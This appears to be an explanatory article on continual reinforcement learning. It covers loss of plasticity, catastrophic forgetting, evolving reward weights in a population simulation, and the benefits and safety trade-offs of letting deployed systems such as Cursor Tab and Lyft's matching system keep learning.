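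In the test, the agent observed only its own actions. A deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, and adding layers raised its interactivity considerably. A network with ReLU units, the usual nonlinear kind, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

These agents kept adapting without accomplishing anything. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest adding interactivity to an ordinary reward as an incentive to explore. They also speculate that an agent able to sustain interactivity could learn reward-seeking behaviour of equal or lower complexity. The experiment tested neither idea.

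### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The collapse of the ReLU network resembles loss of plasticity, a known defect of deep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then kept training the same weights on a long series of new image pairs. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves. Each score measured how well the network learnt a new task, so the fall was not caused by forgetting old ones. Resetting a small share of little-used units during training kept the network able to learn.

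Such failures concern the algorithm and not the objective, though they are often cited against reinforcement learning in changing worlds. A network that can no longer learn earns less reward than it could, so maximising expected return already penalises the defect. Behdin and colleagues similarly consider a problem continual because of its environment and the agent's limits, and they treat loss of plasticity as a difficulty with one kind of solution. They add that researchers often use the optimisers RMSProp and Adam in continual settings, although a 2024 study found both unsuitable for adapting step sizes in a simple continual problem.

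An agent that never stops learning has to retain old skills as well as preserve its plasticity. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) describes the opposite failure to plasticity loss, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites the weights used for an old one. Replaying stored examples of old tasks reduces forgetting but takes ever more storage. A network that resists all change retains old tasks but learns new ones badly, so designers have to trade stability against plasticity.

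### Rewards that change

An agent may also need to change what it finds rewarding. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates a population of creatures that eat plants, reproduce and live for up to about 200 seconds. They all share one policy, which reinforcement learning keeps updating. Each creature's reward is a weighted sum of food eaten, offspring produced, pain, and gains in four "currencies", one of which is coins.

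When a creature becomes a mother, it passes on its reward weights with small changes. For each source of reward, the program compares what the mother has collected with an inherited expectation for its age. The offspring gets a higher weight and expectation if the mother has collected more, and lower ones if it has collected less. Only the weight on pain stays fixed.

Bailey tested the method by making an initial reward harmful. Each coin gave a reward of 0.3 but was useless, and collecting it took time away from eating and reproducing. Populations with a fixed policy always died out when the supply was constant at 50 or more coins every ten seconds. In the main test, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins to more than 100. The table shows how many populations survived.

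| Condition | Faster rise | Slower rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning with fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning with changing rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Learning with changing rewards and genes | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

In the surviving populations without genetic change, the weight on coins fell to 0.03 or 0.04. Creatures that collected many coins had fewer offspring, so fewer newborns inherited a strong taste for coins. When Bailey made coins nourishing, the weight rose to its maximum of 1. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived, but when the poison was stronger, none of 12 did.

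Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The collapse doesn't prove that the fixed reward was wrong, because that reward included a penalty of −1 for early death. Bailey notes that collecting fewer coins would have brought more reward under the original weights, but the population died out before it learned this. The changing weights therefore made up for the agents' failure to learn as well as for a badly chosen reward.

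This simulation also has a fixed rule that only creatures that reproduce pass on their weights, although no formula rewards survival of the population. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, regard such a minimal criterion as an alternative to a reward that ranks every outcome. Evolution requires organisms to survive long enough to reproduce, and many ways of life meet that requirement. The paper also describes algorithms that compare candidates only with others in the same niche, so that one good solution does not displace all the rest. Later adaptation can then build on this variety. Hamidi and Deacon do not consider this approach better than directed search in general, because directed search can be faster when an agent has an accurate model and can check solutions easily.

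### Learning after deployment

Developers usually train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should instead keep learning. Their argument applies to systems that cannot reach an optimal policy but receive a trustworthy reward signal, such as whether a user accepts a suggestion. They exclude problems such as checkers, where a program already plays perfectly.

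Behdin and colleagues give commercial examples of continual learning. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of deployment, data collection and updating takes about two hours. With this method, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride company Lyft introduced a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with riders, and it credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Both examples show that learning in production can work at scale, but they are weaker evidence that continual learning caused the gains, because Behdin and colleagues report no comparison with a frozen copy of either system.

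Continual learning also creates practical problems. Cursor's algorithm needs data from the current model, so every update makes earlier data less useful and the company has to deploy new versions quickly. Operators need fast links from user feedback to training, constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner malfunctions. Lyft ran extensive experiments that alternated between the old and new policies before it introduced its system everywhere. The reward signal can also fail. For example, a worn sensor may reward a robot for the wrong behaviour.

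Critics object that developers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before release, but a policy that keeps changing may become unsafe afterwards. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy also becomes less safe as the world changes around it, and that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules. They cite a large literature on safe reinforcement learning in support.

Recent tests give some support to the critics' objection. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated running robot with a speed limit and removed or restored one of its legs every million steps. In another test, a robot arm had to do a series of jobs without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and remember earlier tasks. Penalising changes to important weights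 helped only partly. The conditions were lenient, because the agents knew when the task changed and had to meet the safety limits only on average.

Periodic retraining is a less risky alternative. Behdin and colleagues accept that it is a form of continual learning, but object that people decide when and how the system changes, which limits it to what they know. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* treats human involvement as an advantage for systems that affect people, such as health apps that choose when to send a prompt. In its scheme, the algorithm learns online during each deployment, and researchers then analyse the data, revise the algorithm and deploy it again. They can change the available actions or the reward itself, which an algorithm that only updates its policy cannot do.
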